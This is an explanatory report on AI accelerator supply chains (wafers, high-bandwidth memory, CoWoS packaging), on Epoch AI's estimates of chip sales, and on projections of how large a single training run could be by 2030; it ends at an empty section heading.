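# AI accelerator production to 2030 and the share one training run can use

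## How accelerators are made, counted and turned into training compute

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic AI models require, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon designs Trainium chips. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months to improve its outputs, and developers train the largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators at once. The size of the largest training run in 2030 therefore depends on how many accelerators factories produce and how many of them one developer can use for a single run. Electric power, training data and money also limit training runs, but the focus here is on accelerator supply.

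### One accelerator and its three inputs

The Nvidia H100 was the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Its computing part begins as a wafer, a bare silicon disc 300 millimetres across. The fabrication plant builds circuits over the whole disc at once, layer by layer. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes the cycle: machines deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating with ultraviolet light, and etch away whatever the developed coating leaves bare. A finished wafer takes hundreds of such steps. Machines then cut it into rectangular dies and test each one. The fraction of dies that work is the yield.

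Nvidia does not own a chip fabrication plant. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), as do Amazon, Nvidia's rival AMD, and Google, which works through the chip firm Broadcom. Analysts often estimate that TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced, or "leading-edge", logic wafers, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI hardware and models. "Leading-edge" here means the process generations that TSMC sells as 5-nanometre and finer.

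A computing die sits idle while it waits for data, so the second input is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically, wired through the silicon and placed beside the computing die. The usual H100 has five working stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* ranks it as the most expensive component of an accelerator.

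The third input is the package that joins the other two. TSMC places the computing die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base. TSMC calls this process CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Epoch AI describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under TSMC's control as well, so one company in Taiwan dominates two of the three inputs.

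Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks (plausibly eight to fourteen) before the designer sells the finished accelerator, and that dies and memory enter packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Packaging failures are expensive because packaging comes last, so a bad package can mean scrapping a good die and several good memory stacks.

### Why the scarcest input sets output

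Each accelerator of a given design needs dies, memory and packaging capacity in fixed proportions, so output over a year is limited by whichever of the three is enough for the fewest accelerators.

Here is an invented case. An accelerator needs two dies and eight memory stacks. In one year the factories can supply 2.4 million good dies, enough for 1.2 million accelerators; 8 million stacks, enough for 1 million; and 800,000 packages. Output is 800,000. Now TSMC doubles its wafer production, and there are dies for 2.4 million accelerators. Output is still 800,000, and the new dies sit in storage. Had TSMC doubled packaging instead, output would have risen to 1 million and stopped there, because memory would have run short. (Yield matters in the same way. If one package in ten fails, the original 800,000 attempts give 720,000 working accelerators, and 160,000 dies and 640,000 stacks go to waste.)

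The three inputs are rarely equally scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of those wafers went into other products, such as phone processors, so TSMC could in principle shift some to accelerators. Other buyers used too little packaging capacity and memory for a similar shift to free up much.

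Storage and chip design both weaken the rule of the minimum. At the end of January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of unfinished product and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI treats the accelerator share of those raw materials as mainly HBM bought ahead of need. A surplus from one quarter can be used in the next, so the rule holds better over a year than over three months. Design matters because it changes how much of each input a chip needs. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80, so a given supply of HBM is enough for fewer H200s. For this reason, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* points out, a count of chips alone does not show which input is limiting production.

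### The H100-equivalent

Accelerators differ too much in performance to compare by number alone, so analysts usually convert each one into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database that supplies many of the figures below, does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of an H100e, and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, as about a quarter.

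An operation is one multiplication or addition. One on decimal numbers is called a FLOP, for floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. "8-bit" means that each number is stored in eight binary digits. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* cites Nvidia's datasheet figure for the H100, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. From here on, one H100e means a rounded 2e15 FLOP/s (a 2 followed by fifteen zeros) at 8-bit precision, and 1e15 at 16-bit.

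The halving at 16-bit follows the rule of thumb that half the precision gives about twice the speed on most accelerators. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because it believes the major laboratories now use it widely, both for training and for running models. The choice hardly affects how chips compare, but it does affect totals in FLOP. The same machines over the same months yield half as many operations at 16-bit as at 8-bit, so anyone who compares two runs without checking their precision can be wrong by a factor of two. The A100, the H100's predecessor, rates about 0.32 H100e based on its 8-bit integer arithmetic. It has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so a training run that relies on that format cannot use the speed behind the rating.

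H100e does not account for memory or for the links between chips. The H200 and the H100 each count as one H100e, though the H200 moves 4.8 terabytes a second between memory and die and the H100 only 3.35. Nvidia claims that the H200 runs one well-known language model up to 1.9 times as fast. The links matter because a large model runs on many chips that must constantly exchange results. In November 2026 Epoch published an index of inference performance (inference is the running of a finished model) that takes both memory and inter-chip communication into account. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, where models carry out long tasks with tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a listing of its hardware research. H100e has therefore lately understated progress in inference by a wide margin. It suits training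 better, because training processes data in large batches and relies more heavily on raw arithmetic.

### Output, stock and operating stock

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Output is the number of accelerators designers sell in a period. Stock is the total they have sold to date. Operating stock is the part of the stock that is installed, connected to power and switched on, and only this part can train a model.

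In 2025 the designers that Epoch AI tracks sold over 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which brought their sales to date to about 20 million. The total number of individual chips also happened to be about 20 million, because many weak chips offset the strong recent ones. The two counts can grow at different rates. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments grew by about 65% in units, to some 800,000 chips, and doubled in computing power, to 2 million H100e.

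A delivered chip may wait for a building, a cooling system or a grid connection. The working assumption here is a delay of one to two quarters between sale and operation. The faster sales grow, the larger the share of chips still waiting. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same pace, about 80% of it would be running with a one-quarter delay, and about 63% with a two-quarter delay. Of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 13 to 16 million would then be in operation.

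Chips also wear out or become too costly to run. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, reasoning that accelerators last several years and that the last two years of sales make up most of the total. That seems fair for the stock as a whole, but frontier training uses newer chips. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, a median of 3.9 years passed between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, so part of the operating stock is always too old for the largest runs.

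### From chips to the size of a run

The compute of a training run, meaning the total number of operations it performs, is a product of five terms:

FLOP of a run = operating stock × concurrent share × FLOP/s per H100e × utilisation × seconds

The concurrent share is the fraction of the world's operating stock that the run uses at the same time. It counts the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time while they wait for memory or for results from other chips, so the properties that H100e leaves out affect utilisation.

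Suppose the operating stock is 10 million H100e and one run uses 1% of it, or 100,000 H100e, for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The chips' combined peak is 100,000 × 2e15 = 2e20 FLOP/s, of which the run achieves 8e19 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64e6 seconds, that comes to about 6.9e26 FLOP. At 16-bit precision, the same run would come to about 3.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI dates the first data centre with 100,000 H100e, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, to September 2024.

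The run in the example uses 1% of the stock for 100 days. Its yearly compute share, the fraction of all the operations the stock could perform in a year, is 1% × 100/365, or about 0.27%, if the stock and its utilisation stay constant. The difference between the two shares matters for forecasts because a developer that used 10% of the world's chips for five weeks would use about as much compute as one that used 1% all year, but would need ten times as many chips in one place or in close communication.

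### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Chip designers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so the stock in the formula is an estimate. Epoch AI's estimation method varies by company, and some methods are more reliable than others.

Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia starts from revenue, which the company reports every quarter. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from computing products for data centres. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models using what executives tell investors, then divides each model's share by an average price estimated from press and analyst reports. For the H100 and H200 in 2024 it uses $25,000 to $32,000, so every $10 billion of revenue corresponds to about 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

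Epoch's model can be checked against Nvidia's own shipment figures. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October, excluding China. (His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because he counted the two dies in each package separately.) Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper estimate is not fully independent of Huang's figure. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) records that when fixing a code error pushed the Hopper count above Huang's, Epoch raised its assumed prices slightly to compensate. Blackwell is therefore the better test, and the model's estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure.

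Google's TPU production takes more steps to estimate. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom accelerators made up some 65% of that, and Google was by far the largest buyer, so Epoch AI estimates TPU spending at roughly $12 billion. It calculates the price of each chip by adding up the cost of the die, memory, packaging and other parts, then applying Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so at a 60% margin Broadcom would sell it to Google for around $12,000. One research firm puts the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money. The mix of TPU models matters even more than the price. When You and colleagues revised their assumptions in January 2026, chiefly to have new TPU generations replace old ones faster, the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

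The clearest miss was Epoch's estimate of how many Trainium2 chips Amazon had produced. Epoch's researchers determined from satellite images and company statements that two campuses built for the AI developer Anthropic would hold about 1.3 million of the chips, and they guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2 in existence. They estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. That figure was below Epoch's range, and Epoch's estimate was 1.8 times as high.

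Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two from bottom to top, and the Trainium2 episode gives some reason to doubt the intervals for smaller designers. The world total is more reliable. Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of computing capacity, and the estimates for its chips have the best evidence. The 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that turned out not to exist amounted to only about 700,000 H100e, under 4% of the stock at the end of 2025. The total is also too low because it leaves out several designers, including Meta and Microsoft, but Epoch AI thinks their chips probably amount to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

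## 2022–2023: Packaging limits the first surge in production

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the language model GPT-4 four months later. Cloud companies and AI developers then ordered far more accelerators than the industry had planned to make. Most of them wanted the H100, which had gone on sale in the second half of 2022. TSMC had ample capacity to make the H100's computing dies, but it did not have enough capacity for CoWoS, the process that joins the dies to their memory, because the market for CoWoS had been small until then.

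### How much production grew in 2023

Published growth figures for 2023 range from 42% to sixfold. The 42% figure is for Nvidia's shipments of data-centre GPUs, which rose from 2.64 million in 2022 to 3.76 million in 2023, according to a count by the semiconductor analysts TechInsights that Data Center Dynamics reported. The sixfold figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the computing power of newly sold accelerators.

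The two figures measure different things. TechInsights counted every GPU sold for data centres, and most were probably smaller cards with ordinary memory, which do not need CoWoS. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia cover the A100, the H100 and the variants of both made for China, and add up to about 1.3 million chips in 2023, a third of the TechInsights total. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, quarterly sales of these chips rose 2.7-fold, from 174,000 to 466,000, while their combined computing power rose 5.8-fold, from 77,000 to 450,000 H100e. Computing power grew faster because sales shifted from the A100 to the H100, which is about three times as powerful.

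The A100 and H100 need packages of about the same size, so each packaging wafer that TSMC moved from A100s to H100s yielded three times the computing power with no new packaging lines. That gain was available only once. By the end of 2023 H100-class chips made up about 95% of these sales, and further growth had to come from more packaging or from the next generation of chips. (The sixfold figure also rests on narrower data than later ones. Epoch AI's estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else.)

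TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024) describes supply as the constraint on growth in 2023, and TechPowerUp quotes Charles Liang, chief executive of the server maker Super Micro, as saying that he could ship more once Nvidia supplied more chips. Neither source identifies the missing component, but it was not logic wafers. According to Epoch AI, the 2 million H100s in optimistic forecasts for 2024 would need about 71,000 wafers, and TSMC was completing roughly 130,000 5-nanometre-class wafers a month. At that rate, it could have made the year's H100 dies in under three weeks. Memory was tighter, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about two thirds of the world's HBM through 2024.

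### How CoWoS joins dies and memory

An HBM stack exchanges data with the computing die over more than a thousand parallel lines. The wiring in an ordinary chip package is too coarse to fit that many connections in so little space, so CoWoS needs the interposer. CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is the order of assembly.

TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer. It etches deep, narrow holes into the surface, fills them with copper, and builds several layers of wiring on top. The methods are much the same as for a computing chip, but the features are larger and there are no transistors. The uncut wafer now holds a few dozen identical interposers.

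In the next stage, called "chip on wafer", machines place the computing dies and memory stacks on the interposers and solder them down through thousands of tiny bumps. Resin fills the gaps and holds the parts in place. TSMC then grinds away the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes is exposed, and adds larger solder bumps there so that signals and power can pass through the silicon.

Next, TSMC cuts the wafer into separate modules and mounts each one on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart to connect to a server's main board. The finished package then goes through a full electrical test, which may be the first to reveal a bad joint.

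Packaging and final testing take about eight weeks, so even a new line that works perfectly from its first day delivers no finished accelerators during that time.

The version described so far is CoWoS-S, in which the whole interposer is silicon. Large interposers of this kind are hard to make. A lithography machine can print at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure, an area known as a reticle, so TSMC has to stitch a larger interposer together from several exposures. A large, thin sheet of silicon also warps and cracks easily, and a single serious defect can ruin it. In CoWoS-L, TSMC uses silicon only for small bridges where neighbouring dies need the finest wiring. It embeds these bridges in a layer of resin and uses coarser wiring elsewhere.

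Nvidia adopted CoWoS-L for Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Blackwell has two computing dies in a package, and its first version had a packaging fault. Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S at 95% to 99% and that of CoWoS-L somewhat lower, though improving through 2025. It puts the price of a wafer at $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

Analysts quote CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month. TSMC does not publish the number. Epoch AI estimates it at 14,000 to 15,000 in December 2023, but elsewhere uses a wider range of 13,000 to 16,000 from industry reports. Calculating how many accelerators those wafers yield requires knowing the package size.

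A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The H100's computing die covers 814 square millimetres, and beside it are six positions for memory stacks, each 11 by 11 millimetres. One position holds a dummy on the usual version. The die and the six positions cover about 1,540 square millimetres, and gaps and margins bring the interposer to roughly two reticles, or 1,716 square millimetres. Dividing the wafer's area by the interposer's gives 41 interposers per wafer.

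The real number is lower, because rectangular interposers leave gaps along the wafer's round edge and the outermost few millimetres of the wafer are unusable. If the interposer is a square 41.4 millimetres on a side and the unusable rim is 3 millimetres wide, a straight grid holds 29 interposers.

Now take a package of 5.5 reticles, or 4,719 square millimetres. Dividing the areas gives 15. As a square it measures 68.7 millimetres on a side, and three rows of three just fit: the outer corners lie 146 millimetres from the centre, and the usable radius is 147. There is no room for a tenth unless TSMC staggers the rows. The larger package has 2.75 times the area of the H100's, but a wafer holds 3.2 times fewer of them because more of the edge goes to waste. (Actual interposers are usually oblong, which changes the counts somewhat.)

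Before any failures, 14,500 wafers a month could yield 420,000 packages of the H100's size or 130,000 of the larger one. An accelerator in the larger package would need 3.2 times the H100's computing power to keep total computing power from falling. The number of packages per wafer falls further as packages grow, and TSMC plans packages of more than nine reticles.

The estimate of 29 packages per wafer can be checked against Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 53% of CoWoS capacity in 2024. If its share was the same in December 2023, it had about 23,000 wafers a quarter, enough for 670,000 H100-sized packages. Given the eight-week lag, these would mostly be chips sold in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 690,000 chips that quarter.

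By the same arithmetic, the roughly 770,000 A100- and H100-class chips that Nvidia sold from February to December 2022 needed only about 2,400 packaging wafers a month.

A single factor for converting wafers to accelerators soon stops working, though. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000, and sold about 3.8 million accelerators, or about 20 per wafer. This is lower than the earlier factor partly because Nvidia sold the chips packaged in the last weeks of 2024 in 2025, when volumes were higher. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to Blackwell, whose larger packages took up a growing part of the packaging lines late in the year.

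Counts per logic wafer can also be mistaken for counts per CoWoS wafer. A note to Epoch AI's figures for CoWoS capacity gives 28 H100s per wafer, but that is the number of good computing dies from one logic wafer. For the H100, this happens to be close to the number of packages per CoWoS wafer, but for other chips the two numbers can be far apart.

### Why the shortage lasted until 2025

At $12,000 a wafer and 29 packages per wafer, CoWoS cost about $410 for each H100, which sold for $25,000 or more. Nvidia could have paid several times as much for packaging and still made a large profit on every extra chip. The shortage persisted because new packaging lines could not be made to work quickly, even with more money.

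Epoch AI gives two reasons: a packaging plant needs complex equipment from many vendors, and its staff need specialised training. The equipment includes machines for placing dies, soldering, moulding, grinding and testing, and a line can run no faster than its slowest stage. If the grinders arrive in spring and the testers in autumn, output doesn't rise until autumn. Every finished package must be tested, and packages with more dies and connections generally take longer to test.

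In 2023 TSMC opened a packaging plant, Advanced Backend Fab 6, with room for up to 83,000 wafers a month, nearly six times the company's CoWoS capacity that December. But that figure includes other kinds of advanced packaging, and Epoch AI found no date by which the plant would be full.

The plan for the end of 2024 was 33,000 to 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month, and TSMC seems to have slightly exceeded it. Using industry reports, Epoch AI later estimated 35,000 to 40,000 for that date. If capacity rose steadily from 14,500 to 37,500 wafers a month during 2024, TSMC processed about 320,000 wafers that year, an average of about 27,000 a month. Multiplying the December rate by twelve gives 450,000, which overstates the year's production by about 40%.

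Demand absorbed all of the new capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025. It estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. It seems safe to say that the lines were close to full, but the exact percentages deserve little weight, because Epoch AI assumes that capacity grew in a straight line between year-end estimates, and in many runs of its model the four designers used more packaging in early 2025 than existed.

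Some of that scarce capacity went into chips that Nvidia then could not sell. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, a reduced-performance version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s. According to Epoch AI's timeline, TSMC packaged nearly all of these between October 2024 and February 2025. At 29 chips per wafer, they used over 20,000 wafers, more than half a month of TSMC's entire CoWoS output at the worst point of the shortage.

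The four designers' share of packaging capacity fell to 83% in the second quarter of 2025 and stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Epoch AI attributes the drop to TSMC's new capacity, which raised the total from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. The export restriction on the H20 probably also contributed, since it removed most of the reason to make more of those chips, and the unsold ones alone had taken up roughly 9% of capacity in the first quarter. The remaining 14% to 17% was not all idle, since it includes chips from designers that Epoch AI does not track, and TSMC's chief executive still described CoWoS as sold out into 2026.

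The relief was also uneven. By mid-2025, CoWoS-S inventory was reportedly building up, while supply of CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needed for Blackwell, remained tight.

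## 2024: The first detailed projection to 2030

With packaging in short supply, it was unclear how far production could grow once TSMC and the memory makers had added their planned capacity. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) estimated how large a training run electric power, chips, data and communication delays would each allow by 2030. Power was the tightest limit, allowing a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's 2e25. Chips were the next tightest, allowing 9e29 FLOP.

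Most of the inputs behind the chip ceiling are ranges that Epoch AI considered 80% likely to contain the true value. A simulation draws a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Simple arithmetic is enough to get fairly close to the medians.

### Leading-edge wafers

The calculation starts with TSMC's output of 5-nanometre and finer wafers. Epoch AI used TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices to put this output at about 180,000 wafers a month in early 2024, with a range of 100,000 to 330,000. The central estimate included 50,000 wafers at 3 nanometres.

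Epoch AI then assumed that wafer production would grow 5% to 20% a year. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's capital spending rose about 15% a year and its wafer capacity about 8%, so capacity grew roughly half as fast as spending. If spending growth rose to 50% a year, to match the growth TSMC expected in AI servers, wafer production would grow 27% a year at the same ratio, which is above Epoch AI's range.

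TSMC would produce 8 million wafers from 2024 through 2029 if it started at 100,000 a month and grew production 5% a year, and 39 million if it started at 330,000 a month and grew 20% a year. Epoch AI's range is slightly narrower, at 10 to 37 million, which makes sense because two extreme values rarely occur together.

About 20% of these wafers, or roughly 2 to 7 million, would go to data-centre GPUs. At 28 good H100-size dies per wafer, that is enough for about 56 to 207 million dies. The 20% is an average over a period when the share rises steeply from a few per cent in 2024.

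### Packaging, memory and the world's stock

In the simulation, packaging and memory determine how fast production grows, and wafer supply only sets an upper limit. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and its recent expansions had ranged from 30% to 100%. For memory, SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow 60% a year, probably measured in revenue, and one analyst firm forecast that volume would grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. HBM volume was on course to double or triple in 2024, but much of that growth came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory.

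Epoch AI compared these plans with the industry's sales forecasts. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year for five years, but some of that growth would come from higher prices, because its operating margin had been rising by about five percentage points a year. If a margin rises from 40% to 45% while costs stay the same, prices have risen about 9%, and 50% more revenue means only about 37% more chips. Epoch AI's figure was around 35%, although its footnote describes the correction as a plain subtraction, which would give 45%. The same correction lowered AMD's forecast for data-centre chips from 70% a year to about 60%.

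Epoch AI used this evidence to estimate that production of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It modelled Nvidia's GPUs and assumed that Google's TPUs and other accelerators would face the same limits, since they depend on the same few suppliers.

Epoch AI also assumed that the FLOP/s of new chips would grow 44% a year, so a chip made in 2030 would equal about 9 H100e (1.44⁶). Combined with 60% annual growth in the number of dies, this would increase the computing power produced 2.3-fold a year, slightly below the 2.5-fold annual growth in sales since 2024.

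The table below applies this to three growth rates. It starts with 2 million H100s made in 2024, the top of the forecasts Epoch AI cited, and adds 2.5 million H100e for everything made earlier. The last column shows 26% of the stock, Epoch AI's central estimate of the share one run could use.

| Growth in dies per year | Stock at end of 2029 (million H100e) | Stock at end of 2030 (million H100e) | One run's 26% (million H100e) |
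|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99 | 185 | 26–48 |
| 60% | 230 | 530 | 60–138 |
| 100% | 610 | 1,750 | 158–455 |

Epoch AI's own simulation put the world total at 2e30 to 4e31 FLOP a year. At 40% utilisation one H100e performs about 2.5e22 FLOP in a year, so that range corresponds to roughly 80 million to 1.6 billion H100e, close to the extremes in the table. (The total must already allow for utilisation. Otherwise the stock would be too small to supply the runs that Epoch AI derives from it.)

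### How much of the stock one run gets

To estimate one developer's share, Epoch AI looked at who had accelerators at the start of 2024. It estimated that Meta and Microsoft each had 150,000 to 600,000 H100e and that Google had the most, with 400,000 to 1.4 million. Google's range is wide because it depends on TechInsights' count of TPU shipments and on a guess that 10% to 90% of them were the powerful version of the chip rather than the economical one. Epoch AI put the world total at 1.5 to 3.5 million. Its best guess for Google's share was 33%, with a range of 20% to 50%.

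It assumed that 80% of a developer's chips could go to training. Multiplying this by 33% gives the 26% in the table, with a range of 16% to 40%.

Epoch AI's main text also gives 10% to 40% as the share of the world's GPUs that a single lab owns, before any deduction for running finished models. This is a different quantity from the 16% to 40%. After the deduction, which leaves 80% of the lab's share, it would be only 8% to 32%. The final results match the 26%.

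A run would last two to nine months. Very long runs make little sense while chips and training methods keep improving, because a developer that starts later with better ones can overtake an earlier run. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months (90% interval 6 to 14), and that training times for the largest language models had been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. On that trend they would reach the limit around 2027. Nine months is therefore a reasonable maximum, but if developers reach it, the typical run in 2030 will be longer than the middle of Epoch AI's two-to-nine-month range.

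### Where the 80% comes from

The argument for 80% has two steps. The first is that a developer should use about as much compute to run a model as to train it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* bases this on a trade-off. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which makes it as good as a larger one while needing less compute to run. Or it can use less compute for training and have the model do more work on each question, for example by generating many answers and picking the best. As a rule of thumb, using ten times more of one kind of compute reduces the other by a factor of ten.

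Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If it raises training to 10 units, it can cut inference to 10, and the total falls from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality. It should shift compute from inference to training until the two are equal.

The rate of exchange need not be one for one. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that raising T by a factor of 10^β lets the developer cut I by a factor of 10^α. Moving a small distance t along this trade-off changes the total to

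T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt).

When total compute is at its minimum, shifting a little between training and inference saves nothing, so the slope at t = 0 must be zero. That requires βT = αI, which makes training's share of the total α/(α + β). If tenfold more training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, then α = 2, β = 1 and training should get two thirds of the total. A very uneven split requires a very uneven trade-off, and Epoch AI found no technique uneven enough to make one use ten times the compute of the other. It considers running out of techniques for trading between the two the most likely way for the argument to fail, since inference could then dominate with no way left to reduce it by training more.

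The second step accounts for developers training a model in one year and running it mostly in the next. If the 2029 model needs 1 unit of compute for training, it will need about 1 unit for inference in 2030. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so the 2030 model needs 4 units. Training therefore uses 4 of the 5 units in 2030, or 80%. Epoch AI confusingly describes the split as a quarter of the total for inference and three quarters for training, which would make training's share 75% rather than 80%.

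The 80% share depends on training compute growing fourfold each year. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the share is g/(g + 1). In the table's middle row, chip production grows 2.3-fold a year, so training compute cannot keep quadrupling once the largest developers have taken all the chips they can get. The share is 70% at 2.3-fold growth and 50% with no growth.

### Does spending at AI companies fit?

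Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so research and development took 74% of the total. By 2025 the two were roughly equal, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

But research and development covers much more than one training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of its research and development compute. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models OpenAI never released. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's final runs together accounted for about 7% of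 its total compute spending in 2024. Their share of the operations actually performed was probably somewhat higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

That is far below 80%, but the 7% is a share of a year's spending, while the 80% is the share of a developer's chips that a run could use at one time. Epoch AI assumed that a developer could put most of its chips on a large run at the start, then switch them to inference. GPT-4.5 allows a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s to train it for three to five and a half months in 2024. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so if growth was steady, it had some 200,000 in the middle of 2024. The run would have used between a fifth and a half of them.

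So 80% looks too high even as a concurrent share. At 50%, with everything else unchanged, the chip ceiling falls from 9e29 to 5.6e29 FLOP. At 20% it falls to about 2e29, no higher than the limit Epoch AI attributed to power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses a similar figure, giving training runs about 20% of the leading company's compute and experiments a larger share. A developer could still choose to put 80% of its chips on one run, but the evidence undermines the idea that developers routinely do so.

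### The result

In Epoch AI's median projection, one training run could use 100 million H100e and reach 9e29 FLOP, about 45,000 times GPT-4's training compute. The ranges are 20 to 400 million H100e and 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

The median agrees with the run formula. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation,

100 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 8e22 FLOP/s.

Reaching 9e29 FLOP at that rate takes 1.1e7 seconds, or 130 days. This is about 4.3 months, close to the geometric mean of two and nine months. The ends of the H100e range also give times between two and nine months, with 72 days for 20 million H100e and 181 days for 400 million.

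As an upper case, Epoch AI assumed that all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nanometres and finer would make GPUs from 2024 until 2030, which would allow a largest training run of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If TSMC's output starts at the central estimate of 180,000 wafers a month and grows 12% a year, six years of production comes to 18 million wafers, or 500 million H100-size dies. Later dies are more powerful, so the average die is worth about 3.3 H100e and the total stock reaches 1.7 billion H100e. A run that uses 26% of that stock for 130 days performs about 4e30 FLOP, near the middle of Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale.

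The top of the range rises fourfold from the main projection, while the bottom rises tenfold. When packaging and memory grow quickly, GPUs already use a large part of the wafers, so using the rest adds less.

Apple bought around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023, so there is a precedent for one customer taking nearly all of a new process, and Nvidia's profits would allow it to outbid phone makers. But the upper case also requires enough packaging and HBM for about ten times as many dies by the end of 2029 as in the table's middle row. The upper case seems best read as a measure of how much silicon there is, and Epoch AI left it out of its main projection.

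### Two figures of 100 million

Epoch AI's analysis uses the figure 100 million in two senses. One is the number of H100e the world would have to produce to support a training run of 2e29 FLOP, the size the fourfold annual trend would reach by 2030. Such a run needs about 16 million H100e for six months at 40% utilisation, which Epoch AI rounds up to almost 20 million. If one lab can get at most about 20% of production, the world has to produce close to 100 million.

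The other is the median number available to a single run. If that is 26% of the stock, the world total is about 385 million.

Someone who takes the second figure for a world total will conclude that there are barely enough chips for the trend, when the median projection allows a run 4.5 times as large. Someone who makes the opposite mistake will think a 2e29 run needs 100 million chips of its own. Epoch AI calls the first figure manufacturing capacity, which suggests output per year, while the second comes from a stock built up over several years. In the table's middle row, annual output passes 100 million H100e in 2029, so the requirement is met on either reading. Neither figure is a count of physical chips. If each chip made in 2030 counts as 9 H100e, 100 million H100e is about 11 million chips.

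### The assumptions most open to doubt

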